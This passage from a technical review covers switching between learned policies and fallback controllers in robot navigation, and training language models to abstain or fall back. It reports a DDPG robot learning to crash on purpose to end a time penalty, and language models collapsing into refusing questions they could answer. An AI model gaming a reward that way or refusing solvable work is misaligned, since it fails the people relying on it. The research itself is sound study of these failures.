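for margins up to 2*e*. In the example, a margin of 0.5 halves the possible loss to 50, and a margin of 1 removes it. The cost is missed improvements. With *m* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the rule is certain to accept the learned policy's action only if that action is truly better by more than 2 points. In the undiscounted version of the wall example, the sideways step is better by 1, so a margin chosen for safety could keep the robot stuck.

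The worst-case loss is also smaller when the fallback controller acts on more of the steps, because those steps add nothing to the loss. If the fallback acts on 90 per cent of steps, weighted by the discount, the worst-case loss in the example without a margin falls from 100 points to 10.

These formulas are hard to apply because *e* is unknown. It is the critic's largest error on the actions being compared, in any state the robot visits, and measuring it would require the true values that the critic is meant to estimate. A designer can still use the formulas to see how strongly the risk depends on γ and why a margin should grow with the critic's error.

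The fallback's own values also leave out the benefit of several learned-policy steps in a row, because they assume that the fallback controller acts after the first one. At the wall, three sideways steps from its end, the sideways and forward steps have equal values because the fallback would make no use of the sideways progress. The learned policy's step has the higher value only at the last position, where one more sideways step clears the wall and the fallback can drive straight to the target. Recomputing the values with that improvement included also gives the learned policy control one position earlier, and a third round covers all three steps. If the learned policy's proposals stay fixed and every value is exact, no round makes the combination worse. Ordinary training mixes these rounds together and uses inexact values, so it can account for later steps by the learned policy but loses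 this guarantee.

### Why the comparison favours the learned policy

The error bound is the same for both proposed actions, but the errors arise differently. Training moves the actor towards the actions the critic scores highest, and some of those score highest only because the critic overestimates them. The fallback's action doesn't depend on the critic, so it isn't selected for being overestimated.

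For example, suppose the actor picks the action with the highest estimated value from ten candidates. All ten have the same true value as the fallback's action, and all eleven estimates have independent errors from the same distribution. Each of the eleven actions is then equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the learned policy gets control 10 times in 11, even though its action is no better than the fallback's. With a hundred candidates, it would get control 100 times in 101.

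The comparison can still favor the candidates when the fallback's action is better. If errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the fallback's true value is higher by 0.5, the highest-rated of ten candidates still wins about two times in three. More data about the fallback doesn't by itself solve this. If the critic knew the value of the fallback's action exactly and the candidates were just as good as that action, the fallback would win only when the critic underrated all ten. With errors as likely to be high as low, that happens once in 1,024 times.

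This is a case of *overestimation bias*, a familiar problem in Q-learning. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if *m* actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. For ten actions that is about 0.82. They also show that, even if the errors aren't independent, the highest estimate is too high whenever the estimates are right on average across the actions but not all individually right.

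*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the bias can compound because Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next step in its training target. Correcting the continuation policy with a target that takes the higher of just two next estimates introduces a smaller bias of the same kind, one third under the same evenly spread errors.

DDPG follows the slope of its value estimates instead of searching a list of candidate actions, so it was less obvious that it would suffer from overestimation bias. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does under some basic assumptions, then measured the bias on two simulated tasks, a hopping robot and a walking one. They averaged DDPG's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the returns the policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high over a million training steps. Their remedy trains two critics and uses the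 lower of the two estimates in the training target.

If the critic overrates both proposals by the same amount, say 50 points, their order stays the same, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out for Q-learning in general. Only a difference between the two errors biases the comparison, and Fujimoto and colleagues didn't measure that difference because they had no fallback controller. The ten-candidate calculation also exaggerates the effect. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so ten neighbouring moves count as far fewer than ten independent ones.

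More experience reduces the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound on the bias for Q-learning on a simple test problem. The bound grows with reward noise and the number of actions, and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

Switching also corrects the critic's overestimates of the learned policy's actions, but it can leave underestimates in place. When the critic overrates an action, the robot carries it out, the disappointing result enters the replay buffer, and the estimate falls. When the critic underrates an action, the fallback controller acts instead, and the buffer gets no evidence about the rejected action. Hu and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the critic stores each value separately in a table. If the best action starts with a lower estimate than the fallback's, the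 robot never tries it, so the estimate never changes.

The direction of the bias may therefore reverse during training. Experience corrects early errors that favour the learned policy, but errors that favour the fallback can persist. In Shadow mode, the learned policy took more steps at first and very few by the end, which fits this account. But this is weak evidence, because a good solution to that task also leaves most steps to the fallback.

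### Why a deferring agent stops improving

Agent-chosen switching has a different weakness. Suppose the network outputs a sideways move together with a decision *d* below the threshold η. The fallback controller acts, and the robot moves forward. If the network had output a backward move, or a better sideways one, with the same *d*, exactly the same thing would have happened. The exact value of the network's output therefore doesn't depend on the proposed move:

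$$Q\big(s,(a^{L},d)\big)=Q(s,a^{F})\quad\text{whenever } d\le\eta$$

While the agent defers in a state, the gradient that guides DDPG's actor is zero with respect to the proposed move, so the agent can't learn from that state how to improve its proposal.

As a result, the agent can get stuck deferring. Early in training the learned policy's moves are poor, so acting usually earns less than deferring. Training therefore lowers *d*, and the agent defers more. Its moves then stop improving, so acting still looks worse than deferring.

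The replay buffer may make the trap harder to escape. If it stores the network's own output, the critic learns from a successful fallback run that deferring was a good decision, but learns nothing about the moves the fallback made.

The decision output has a similar problem. Because of the threshold, the exact value is constant in *d* on either side of η and jumps at η itself. Only the critic's smoothing of that jump gives *d* a slope to follow. Suppose the robot instead acted on the learned policy's move with probability *d*. The value would then be

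$$d\,Q(s,a^{L})+(1-d)\,Q(s,a^{F})$$

and its slope in *d* would be $Q(s,a^{L})-Q(s,a^{F})$, the very difference that Q-value comparison tests. The slope for improving the move would be proportional to *d*, so it would fade as deferring became more likely. Language models that learn when to fall back can suffer a related loss of gradient once their choice is nearly certain.

There is a close parallel in research on safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one before the system carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the problem *action aliasing*: many unsafe actions lead to the same safe action, and so to the same reward and next state. They prove that all of these actions have the same exact value, which they call a flat-lining critic. With a safety filter, the estimates are flat only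 in the directions that lead to the same safe action. The problem is more severe with deferring, because every possible move leads to the fallback's action, so the estimates are flat in all directions.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic for one fixed state and then updated a policy 50 times to raise the critic's estimate. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action. With the filter inside the environment, the policy's proposals never became safe, and even after the filter corrected them, they would not have reached the best safe action. They add that an imperfect critic may reduce the problem, since its errors can leave some slope where an exact critic would have none. But that slope might not point towards a better action.

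Shadow mode's distance penalty applies on every step, whichever controller acts, so the proposed action affects the reward even while the agent defers. Moving the proposal one unit closer to the fallback's action $a^{F}$ raises the reward by λ, which again gives the actor a slope toward $a^{F}$, now of constant size. Markgraf and colleagues discuss a squared distance, whose slope shrinks as the two actions get closer.

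*Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies such a penalty more selectively. It clips each action to a range set by an expert's rules, which removes the gradient, and the penalty restores one only when the proposed action lies outside the range. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) instead separates the policy's update from the step that makes its actions acceptable, so the lost gradient no longer matters. Penalizing the agent for taking control, as Jacq and colleagues do, wouldn't restore the gradient, because that penalty is zero on every step where the agent defers.

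At the wall, this slope leads to the fallback's useless push, so the benefit is probably indirect. Once the two proposals nearly coincide, acting is no worse than deferring, so training does little to lower *d* further. Random noise can then occasionally give control to the learned policy, whose moves vary around a sensible one.

With λ at 2, the penalty is also small compared with the reward for a detour. If the fallback proposes a full step forward and the network a full step sideways, the distance between them is √2 and the penalty is about 2.8. Three such steps add up to a penalty of about 8.5 points, while arriving scores 593 points more than staying stuck.

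The dense reward in shadow mode instead affects the choice between acting and deferring. It subtracts 2 points for each collision with the wall and adds 2 points for each unit of progress towards the target. If the fallback's blocked pushes count as collisions, deferring at the wall loses 3 points per step, and almost any move along the wall loses less. The critic can estimate a higher value for acting than for deferring long before the robot first gets around the wall.

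Both remedies prevented the collapse in Gassert and Althoff's experiments, which fits the explanation. But they didn't measure the gradients, so the missing slope is a likely but unproven cause. Poor exploration under a sparse reward could also have contributed.

Q-value comparison avoids the trap because its critic scores actions as if the robot carried them out. The actor can follow the gradient of those scores in every state, including those where the fallback controller has control. In those states the gradient may be unreliable, because the buffer contains mostly the fallback's actions and the critic has to extrapolate to others. Even so, it leaves room for later correction, unlike a gradient of exactly zero.

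A learned switch can have the same protection if the actor trains on a critic that scores moves and the switching decision is trained separately. Xie and colleagues built their navigation system this way, so its actor can improve even while the simple controller is driving.

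## A robot that learned when to use its simple controller

In 2018, six years before shadow mode, Xie and colleagues presented a navigation system that combined features of the two main switching rules. It treats the choice of who acts as an action trained by reward, as in agent-chosen switching, and selects the option with the higher estimated value, as in Q-value comparison. But the network estimates the values of the options "let the learned policy act" and "let the controller act", and never compares the two motor commands. Xie and colleagues wanted the controller only during training, so their final system uses only the learned policy.

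### The simple controller

The robot has laser scans, its current speed and the target's position relative to itself. From these the learned policy sets a forward speed *v* and a turning speed *ω*. The fallback controller uses only the target's position:

$$v=P_l\,x,\qquad \omega=P_r\,y$$

Here *x* is how far ahead the target lies and *y* is how far to the side, while the *gains* $P_l$ and $P_r$ are fixed numbers that set how strongly the robot responds. The controller doesn't use the laser, so the robot drives into anything in its way. Like the fallback controller in the wall example, it works on open floor and fails when an obstacle stands between the robot and the target, but here a collision ends the episode.

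*Reinforcement Learning Based Mapless Robot Navigation* (Xie, 2019), a doctoral thesis that also describes this work, explains that the controller is crude because a more elaborate one might bias the learning and keep the network from reaching the best policy late in training.

### A value for the switch

The method is called Assisted DDPG, or AsDDPG. It keeps DDPG's actor and gives the critic two branches. One scores motor actions and trains the actor, as in ordinary DDPG. The other sees only the state and outputs two numbers, the value of using the learned policy now (σ = 1) and the value of using the controller now (σ = 0). The robot follows whichever has the higher number. The branches Xie and colleagues describe have separate training targets:

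$$y^{\text{action}}=r+\gamma\,Q^{A}\big(s',\pi^{L}(s')\big)$$

$$y^{\text{switch}}=r+\gamma\,\max_{\sigma'}Q\big(s',\sigma'\big)$$

The first uses the learned policy alone as its continuation policy, and the second uses the combined policy. To limit overestimation, one copy of the switch network picks the better option at the next step, and a second copy that changes more slowly estimates that option's value.

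Each record in the replay buffer includes σ and the executed motor action. The action branch ignores σ and the switch branch ignores the motor action, so every step trains both branches. If the controller drives the robot forward, the action branch learns the value of driving forward in that state, and the switch branch learns the value of handing over to the controller.

Comparing Q-values is biased towards the learned policy partly because the actor trains on those Q-values and can learn to exploit their errors. Learning separate values for the switch removes this source of bias, because the actor never trains on them.

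The separation also has a drawback, because the estimated value of "use the learned policy" comes from records that older versions of the policy produced. Suppose half the records near an obstacle come from when the policy still crashed there, and half from after it learned to get through. The estimate falls between the value of crashing and the value of getting through, even though the current policy always gets through. Random exploration noise on the policy's actions lowers the estimate further. Both effects follow from the algorithm and bias the choice toward the controller, although Xie and colleagues didn't measure them.

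This lag disappears when neither option is still learning. *BAT* (2026) estimates the value of choosing each of two fixed controllers for a humanoid robot, and *Learning When to Switch* (2025) uses Q-learning to decide when to switch between two fixed strategies. In both, the options don't change, so old records of them remain accurate.

If the robot always chooses the option with the higher estimated value, it can also fail to correct underestimates of the learned policy, as in Q-value comparison. The published algorithm adds noise to the motor action but not to the switch. Xie later wrote that the switch also needed hand-tuned noise, and that such noise rarely gives the right balance between exploring and exploiting.

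### Charging for the controller's help

Xie and colleagues also made the controller less rewarding to use. Apart from a large reward for arriving and a large penalty for crashing, the robot receives at each step

$$r_t=\kappa\,\big((d_{t-1}-d_t)\,\Delta t-C\big)$$

where *d* is the distance to the target, Δ*t* is the length of a step and *C* is a charge for time. The factor κ is 1 when the learned policy acts. When the controller acts and the bracket is positive, κ drops to a smaller number such as 0.5, so a step worth 0.2 under the learned policy earns 0.1 under the controller. Negative rewards stay at full size, since halving them would make the controller's bad steps look better.

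This penalty is the reverse of the one in Jacq and colleagues' lazy-action method, which penalizes the agent for acting itself. Penalizing use of the simple controller makes sense here because the learned policy will soon have to drive alone and needs the practice.

Xie and colleagues call the penalty essential for stable switching, but they don't show a training run without it. It may be needed because the two options have nearly the same value on open floor once the policy can drive straight, so small errors would flip the choice back and forth. The penalty separates the two values. Xie and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could train the robot without the penalty and compare.

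The penalty for using the controller can also favor worse driving. If a direct run under the controller would earn 10 points of progress at the full rate, the penalty cuts this to 5, so a wandering run under the learned policy that earns 7 scores higher. Midway through training with their best controller, Xie and colleagues saw smooth paths that took longer than necessary, and they suspected that the penalty was the cause.

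The stored record may add to the problem because it contains a single reward that both branches use. The same forward move enters the buffer with its full reward if the learned policy made it and half the reward if the controller did, and the action branch can't distinguish the two cases. If the controller supplied most of the data, the actor may learn to undervalue the direct driving it was supposed to learn. Halving the reward only for the switch branch would avoid this.

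### Good, fast and slow guides

To test how much the controller's quality matters, Xie and colleagues kept the turning gain at 1 and trained with forward gains of 0.1, 1 and 10. The controller drives well with a forward gain of 1. With a gain of 10 it drives too fast, overshoots the target and has to turn round, and with 0.1 it barely accelerates. They trained in two simulated worlds, one empty and one with a few obstacles, and examined 200 episodes from each of three stages of training. In the empty world the fallback share fell as follows.

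| Controller | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (gain 1) | 99% | 58% | 27% |
| Fast (gain 10) | 95% | 41% | 4% |
| Slow (gain 0.1) | 59% | 21% | 4% |

The learned policy easily outperformed the slow controller and quickly took over from it. The good controller was still in use after about 8,000 episodes. With obstacles, the controllers acted on only about half of the steps even at the early stage, because they couldn't steer around anything. By the late stage, each of the three acted on 1 per cent.

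The penalty for using the controller makes its falling share of steps weaker evidence that the learned policy has become better. In an empty room, a well-tuned controller leaves little to improve, but because its steps earn half the reward, the agent will favor a policy that is only as good or slightly worse. Shadow mode had no such penalty, and its fallback share stayed high.

In the empty world, the learned policy first took over the opening few steps of each episode, whichever controller it trained with. Each episode started with the robot facing in a random direction, and the first turn had a large effect on the total reward. The fast controller sometimes circled the target because it arrived at speed from a bad angle. The policy prevented this by choosing a better heading at the start and leaving the rest of the drive to the controller.

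In the world with obstacles, the fast controller did more harm. The network learned much more slowly with it, and halfway through training the robot still hovered around the target, although the controller was by then acting on almost no steps. The controller's earlier runs had presumably shaped the policy through the replay buffer. The fallback share measures only how often the controller currently acts, so it can be low while the policy still behaves badly because of what it learned from the controller.

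Xie and colleagues conclude that the controller has little effect on final performance after enough training. They support this with plots of the robot's paths and the share of steps on which the fallback acted late in training, but they don't tabulate final scores for each gain or say how many training runs each result is based on. The effect on learning speed is better supported. They add that the network stops using a badly tuned controller early and then has to learn from random exploration, while a better controller guides it for longer.

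*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) found a similar pattern with a method that blends the two actions, giving more weight to whichever source is more certain. On a simulated navigation task, the policy failed to learn in the time allowed when its guide moved at random. A controller that headed for the target but couldn't avoid obstacles helped a lot, and one that could do both gave the fastest and steadiest learning. A guide apparently needs some competence at the task but doesn't have to be able to finish it. Havenstrom, Sterud and colleagues (2020), in *Proportional integral derivative controller assisted reinforcement learning for path following*, suggest that an imperfect controller might even be preferable because it exposes the learner to more situations, but Xie and colleagues' fast controller did that and slowed learning.

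### Learning to crash

The hardest test used a more cluttered world and a sparse reward. The robot lost a constant amount at each step and gained only by reaching the target. At first, plain DDPG mostly ran out of time. After about 80,000 training steps, it had learned to drive into obstacles instead, because it had hardly ever reached the target and a crash ended the episode, which stopped the time penalty.

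AsDDPG went through the same phase much faster. It learned to crash within about 3,000 steps, and then learned to reach the target. The controller had driven the robot towards targets from the beginning and reached them whenever the way was clear, so the buffer contained arrivals, the only events that made a long drive worthwhile.

The penalty, as Xie and colleagues define it, never applied in this environment because the reward on an ordinary step was always negative. The switch still worked well enough for the policy to learn, so the penalty may be essential only when the reward is dense.

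The sparse reward also gave better driving in the one comparison the paper shows, where the robot reached its target in 43 steps, against 53 for a policy trained with the dense reward. Under the dense reward, which gives credit for every bit of progress, the robot slowed down and passed close to the obstacle, whereas under the sparse reward it took a wider path and kept its speed.

Plain DDPG is a weak baseline here, as it was for shadow mode, because it never trains on the controller's data. A follow-up paper, *Learning with Stochastic Guidance for Navigation* (Xie, Miao and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to separating the effect of the data from the effect of the switch. It adds a second simple controller, which turns away from nearby obstacles, and a switch that chooses at random using learned probabilities. Neither simple controller could do the task alone. Yet over five training runs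 in a world with a few obstacles, a switch with fixed, equal probabilities clearly improved on plain DDPG. Xie reports that this fixed switch learned fastest of all for the first 20,000 steps, then finished last among the switches. Much of the early benefit therefore came from having the controllers' experience, while knowing when to use them helped later.

A greedy version of the learned switch, similar to the one in AsDDPG, performed between the two, with much more variable reward. Xie, Miao and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. They also let the switch choose only once per second, or every five control steps. This should make it easier to learn which controller to use, because using the wrong one for five steps affects the reward more clearly than using it for one.

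### Driving without the controller

Removing the simple controllers after training did little harm in simulation. Xie compared the trained system with and without them, using the random switch. In the simpler world, where the controllers still acted on about 12 per cent of steps, removing them lowered success from 92 to 90 per cent and raised crashes from 2 to 6 per cent. In the cluttered world, where they acted on 18 per cent of steps, removing them raised success from 81 to 83 per cent and cut crashes from 5 to 1 per cent. Xie's explanation is that the random switch still makes exploratory choices after training, and one bad choice in a tight space can cause a collision.

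For the real-world test, Xie and colleagues trained AsDDPG in a more realistic simulator and ran the learned policy on a wheeled Pioneer robot without further training. The robot visited several targets in a room with obstacles and hit nothing. A conventional planner gave it a chain of nearby points to aim for, and it used a map of the empty room to work out its position. Xie and colleagues show one trajectory in one room, with no success rate over repeated trials and no comparison with plain DDPG on the same robot. The test did not use the simple controller, so it provides no evidence about switching on a real robot. The agent also learned to crash on purpose during training, so the test doesn't suggest that it could have been trained on a real robot.

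*Bayesian Controller Fusion* gives reason for caution about removing the controller after training. There, too, a policy trained with a guide drove very well alone in its training simulator. On a real robot in a cluttered office, the policy alone collided on both test routes, while *Bayesian Controller Fusion* completed both by relying on the hand-written controller wherever the policy was uncertain. With a real robot arm, the policy alone succeeded in 78.6 per cent of reaches. Blending it with the hand-written controller raised this to 98.2 per cent, the same rate as the hand-written controller alone.

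## Language models that choose between attempting a task and falling back

A language model that can't solve a problem can fall back without a second controller by writing "I don't know", undoing its changes to a file or passing the job to another model. Training by reward can teach it when to do so, but the model may collapse to the fallback, as happened in shadow mode. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the way ordinary training methods follow the reward and proposes a replacement called GracefulRL.

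Unlike a per-step controller, their model carries out the fallback itself, and each attempt as a whole counts as a success, a fallback or an error. Every fallback earns the same fixed reward, and control doesn't pass back and forth. For a robot with two controllers, by contrast, the value of deferring depends on the state and on which controller acts next, and the learned policy may regain control a moment later. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain at any point in its answer, which is closer to a step-by-step choice, but abstaining still ends the answer. The nearest equivalent to a per-step controller is *RelayLLM* (2026), in which a small model can call a larger one to write a stated number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and then continues by itself.

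### The break-even point

Arora and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success, *c* for a fallback and 0 for an error, with *c* between 0 and 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

Falling back gives a guaranteed reward of *c*, so the model should attempt the task when its probability of success, *p*, is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.4, the model should attempt a task it can solve half the time but fall back on one it can solve a third of the time.

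Other researchers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. An attempt then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 therefore corresponds to *c* = 0.5, and a penalty of 10 to *c* ≈ 0.91.

The probability *p* describes the model's current skill. If the model solves 20 per cent of tasks today and *c* is 0.4, falling back is the better choice for now, even if practice would raise its success rate to 80 per cent.

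### Why the gradient shrinks

Ordinary policy-gradient methods adjust the model to raise its expected reward, $J=p_S+c\,p_F$, where $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The simplest case is a policy with three adjustable scores, one per outcome, and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of *J* with respect to the score *z* of outcome *k* is

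$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,(r_k-J)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for that outcome. The push on an outcome depends on how far its reward exceeds the average, but also on how often the outcome occurs.

Suppose the fallback reward *c* is 0.4 and the probabilities of success, fallback and error are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected reward is 0.46, and the push towards success is 0.3 × 0.54, or 0.162. If the policy drifts to probabilities of 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001, the reward for success is still 0.6 higher than for a fallback, but the push towards success falls to about 0.0006, which is 270 times weaker.

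Arora and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in larger networks, including language models, if the network's outputs don't change too steeply with its weights. As any outcome's probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the total probability of the other outcomes. This is harmless if the near-certain outcome is success, but if it is the fallback, further training barely increases how often the model attempts the task.

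A language model's attempts have consequences it could learn from, but it makes too few attempts. This differs from the cause suggested for shadow mode, where a proposed move had no effect at all while the agent deferred.

### A maze with a safe square

To test this with little compute, Arora and colleagues built SafeMaze, a 15-by-15 grid in which an agent can either solve a maze to reach a goal or take an open passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or exceeding the 50-step limit counts as an error. The agent is a small image-processing network with 4 million parameters, not a language model, and it starts with a little training on routes to both places. The goal is always reachable within the step limit, so an agent that always goes to the safe square is giving up on mazes it could learn to solve.

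They first trained it with GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that sample a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score better than the others. With *c* at 0.4, both reached a fallback rate of 100 per cent within a few updates. Varying *c* under RLOO gave these results:

| Fallback reward *c* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The fallback disappears and errors stay frequent |
| 0.2 | Some success remains, but learning soon plateaus |
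| 0.3 or more | The agent always falls back |

The agent's initial success rate was about 0.2. An attempt was worth more than the safe square when *c* was 0.1 and less when *c* was 0.3, so training pushed the agent toward always attempting or always taking the safe square. A designer would have to guess a workable *c* from the agent's initial skill, and the guess would become outdated as the agent improved.

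Adding an entropy bonus, a common remedy for premature certainty that rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, didn't help here. GRPO collapsed to the fallback at every bonus strength tested, and so did RLOO up to a strength of 0.3. At a strength of 1, RLOO produced an agent that always made an error. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient of an entropy bonus also vanishes as a choice becomes certain, which is when the bonus is most needed.

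### An objective that keeps its gradient

GracefulRL replaces the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back. Taking the logarithm of a probability divides its slope by the probability, which cancels the factor that made the gradient shrink. In the example with a success probability of 0.001, the push towards success is now about 0.6, a thousand times stronger than before. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient stays above a fixed size when fallback or error is almost certain, provided that the network can still shift probability towards a better outcome.

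The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose the model attempts a task with probability *q* and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Setting the slope with respect to *q* to zero gives

$$q=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{1-c}{1-p}\Big)$$

The model should always attempt the task if *p* is at least *c*, the same break-even point as before. Below that point, never trying maximises expected reward, but the best policy under GracefulRL still tries some of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.1, the model would attempt the task about 22 per cent of the time. These attempts let it keep practising but also cause errors that a perfectly cautious model would avoid.

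The proof applies to the exact gradient, but training estimates it from a batch of attempts. If every attempt in the batch is a fallback, the estimate is zero, as under RLOO. At a success probability of 0.001, a batch of 64 attempts contains a success about 6 per cent of the time. In SafeMaze with *c* at 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per task still collapsed to the fallback, while runs with 64 still had some successes. GracefulRL therefore uses more computation to make the collapse less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

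In SafeMaze, GracefulRL also outperformed two stronger baselines, with higher success and lower error rates than either after 20,000 updates, over three random seeds. One baseline sets the fallback reward to a fraction of the agent's current success rate, so that attempting is always worthwhile on average. The other, Delightful Policy Gradient, modifies the updates to keep the policy from getting stuck when it is nearly certain to make a bad choice.

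### Mathematics and Minesweeper

For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each learned five levels of caution at once. A sentence added after each problem specified the level, from an instruction to always attempt an answer (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8).

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In every hundred problems, the extra abstentions replaced about 70 wrong answers and 3 right ones, so the model abstained mostly on problems it would have got wrong.

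The cautious model still answered too often to maximize its own reward. The bold setting had an error rate of 79.1 per cent, so it solved at most 20.9 per cent of the problems, which means the cautious one solved at most 17.8 per cent. The cautious model was right on at most two-thirds of the problems it answered, below the break-even point of 80 per cent. Its average reward was at most 0.76, whereas abstaining on everything would have earned 0.8. This may be partly because GracefulRL encourages attempts below break-even. Many users would still prefer this model to one that never answers, which suggests that *c* = 0.8 overstates what an abstention is worth to them.

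The results for the smaller model matched those in SafeMaze. With *c* at 0.4, RLOO taught it to abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21 per cent success with 58 per cent abstention. Tying the fallback reward to the current success rate led both models to abstain too little. The smaller model had almost stopped abstaining by about update 260. The larger one abstained on roughly 30 per cent of problems for a while, then abruptly stopped abstaining at about update 850.

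Arora and colleagues also tested the larger model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions from fields such as medicine and history. They measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The model's F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590. The transfer looks modest, though, because about 45 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled set.

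Minesweeper comes closer to a step-by-step choice. A 4-billion-parameter model uncovered cells on a 6-by-6 board with six hidden mines. Clearing every safe cell was a success, hitting a mine was an error, and reaching the turn limit unharmed was a fallback. The model could always play safe by choosing a cell it had already uncovered, which used up a turn and changed nothing. These are the results on 500 new boards:

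| Training method | Error | Fallback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (*c* = 0) | 17.0% | 15.6% | 67.4% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.25 | 13.4% | 20.6% | 66.0% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.5 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 77.4% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.75 | 5.6% | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| RLOO, *c* = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At *c* = 0.5, rewarding the fallback also raised success by 10 points. Arora and colleagues suggest that careful play leads to safer positions, from which the model can finish the board. The model trained only on success made most of its errors late in the game, when a safe move that left the board unfinished earned nothing but a gamble could still earn the reward. The 10-point gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of 500 boards, but it could partly reflect differences between training runs, since success doesn't rise steadily with *c* and the table appears to show one run per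 setting.

Arora and colleagues cite corrupted databases and broken code as motivation for their work, but they lacked the computing power to test coding agents or long tasks. They also trained the models only on fresh attempts by the current model, whereas the robot systems learn from stored data.

### Why some models collapse and others don't

Several groups have used ordinary policy gradients to train language models to abstain, and not all of them saw a collapse. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On a factual question benchmark with retrieved documents, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. When they raised the reward for abstaining, moving the break-even point from 0.25 to 0.5 and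 then 0.75, abstention rose from 15 to 24 and then 34 per cent, with no collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that tuning this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and false answers.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same three rewards in *KARL* but got a very different result. Accuracy fell early in training at every batch size they tried, and at a batch size of 64 the model soon abstained on every question.

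Che and colleagues show that a collapse can occur only if answering everything scores worse on average than abstaining, which accounts for much of the difference. Before training, Wei and colleagues' model gave more right answers than wrong ones when it had documents, so answering scored better than abstaining. Gao and colleagues' Llama model, which had no documents, met the condition for collapse, starting with 38.7 per cent right and 55.3 per cent wrong. SafeMaze agents with *c* at 0.3 or more also met it. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a collapse, however. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Qwen model began with far more wrong answers than right ones, yet it still answered about a third of the questions after training.

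The second condition is that the decision to answer depends on parts of the network that all questions share. Losses on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control run they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three pairs of runs gave this result, which is good evidence that the model had become less likely to answer easy questions without losing its ability to answer them correctly.

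Language-model training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this penalty may not prevent a collapse. Che and colleagues prove that the gradient of the usual penalty shrinks by the same factor as the reward gradient, and they measured both at essentially zero in the collapsed model. A collapse is not always permanent, since their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered after staying collapsed for about 6,000 updates.

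GRPO can also cancel the effect of the chosen reward, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If a group contains one answer and many abstentions, a right answer and a wrong one then have equally large effects on training, whatever the penalty for errors. Che and colleagues show that this moves the break-even point to 0.5, so a model meant to have a break-even point of 0.8 would learn to answer questions it has a 60 per cent chance of getting right.

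Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always favour abstaining. They instead reward abstention only when no answer in the group is correct, and in the first stage of training they reward only correct answers on half the questions. The Llama model then answered 42.7 per cent of questions correctly and 16.7 per cent wrongly, compared with 34.9 and 11.5 per cent under the fixed rewards. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers on every question, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because it produced no abstentions to reinforce. *TIAR* (2026) also makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's success rate on each question.

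The workable range of *c* can be much wider than in SafeMaze. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with several error penalties. The model learned to abstain selectively at penalties from 1 to 10, equivalent to *c* between 0.5 and 0.91, and abstained on everything at 20. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97 per cent around update 80 but fell back to 10 per cent by update 300, so stopping that run early would have made it look like a collapse.

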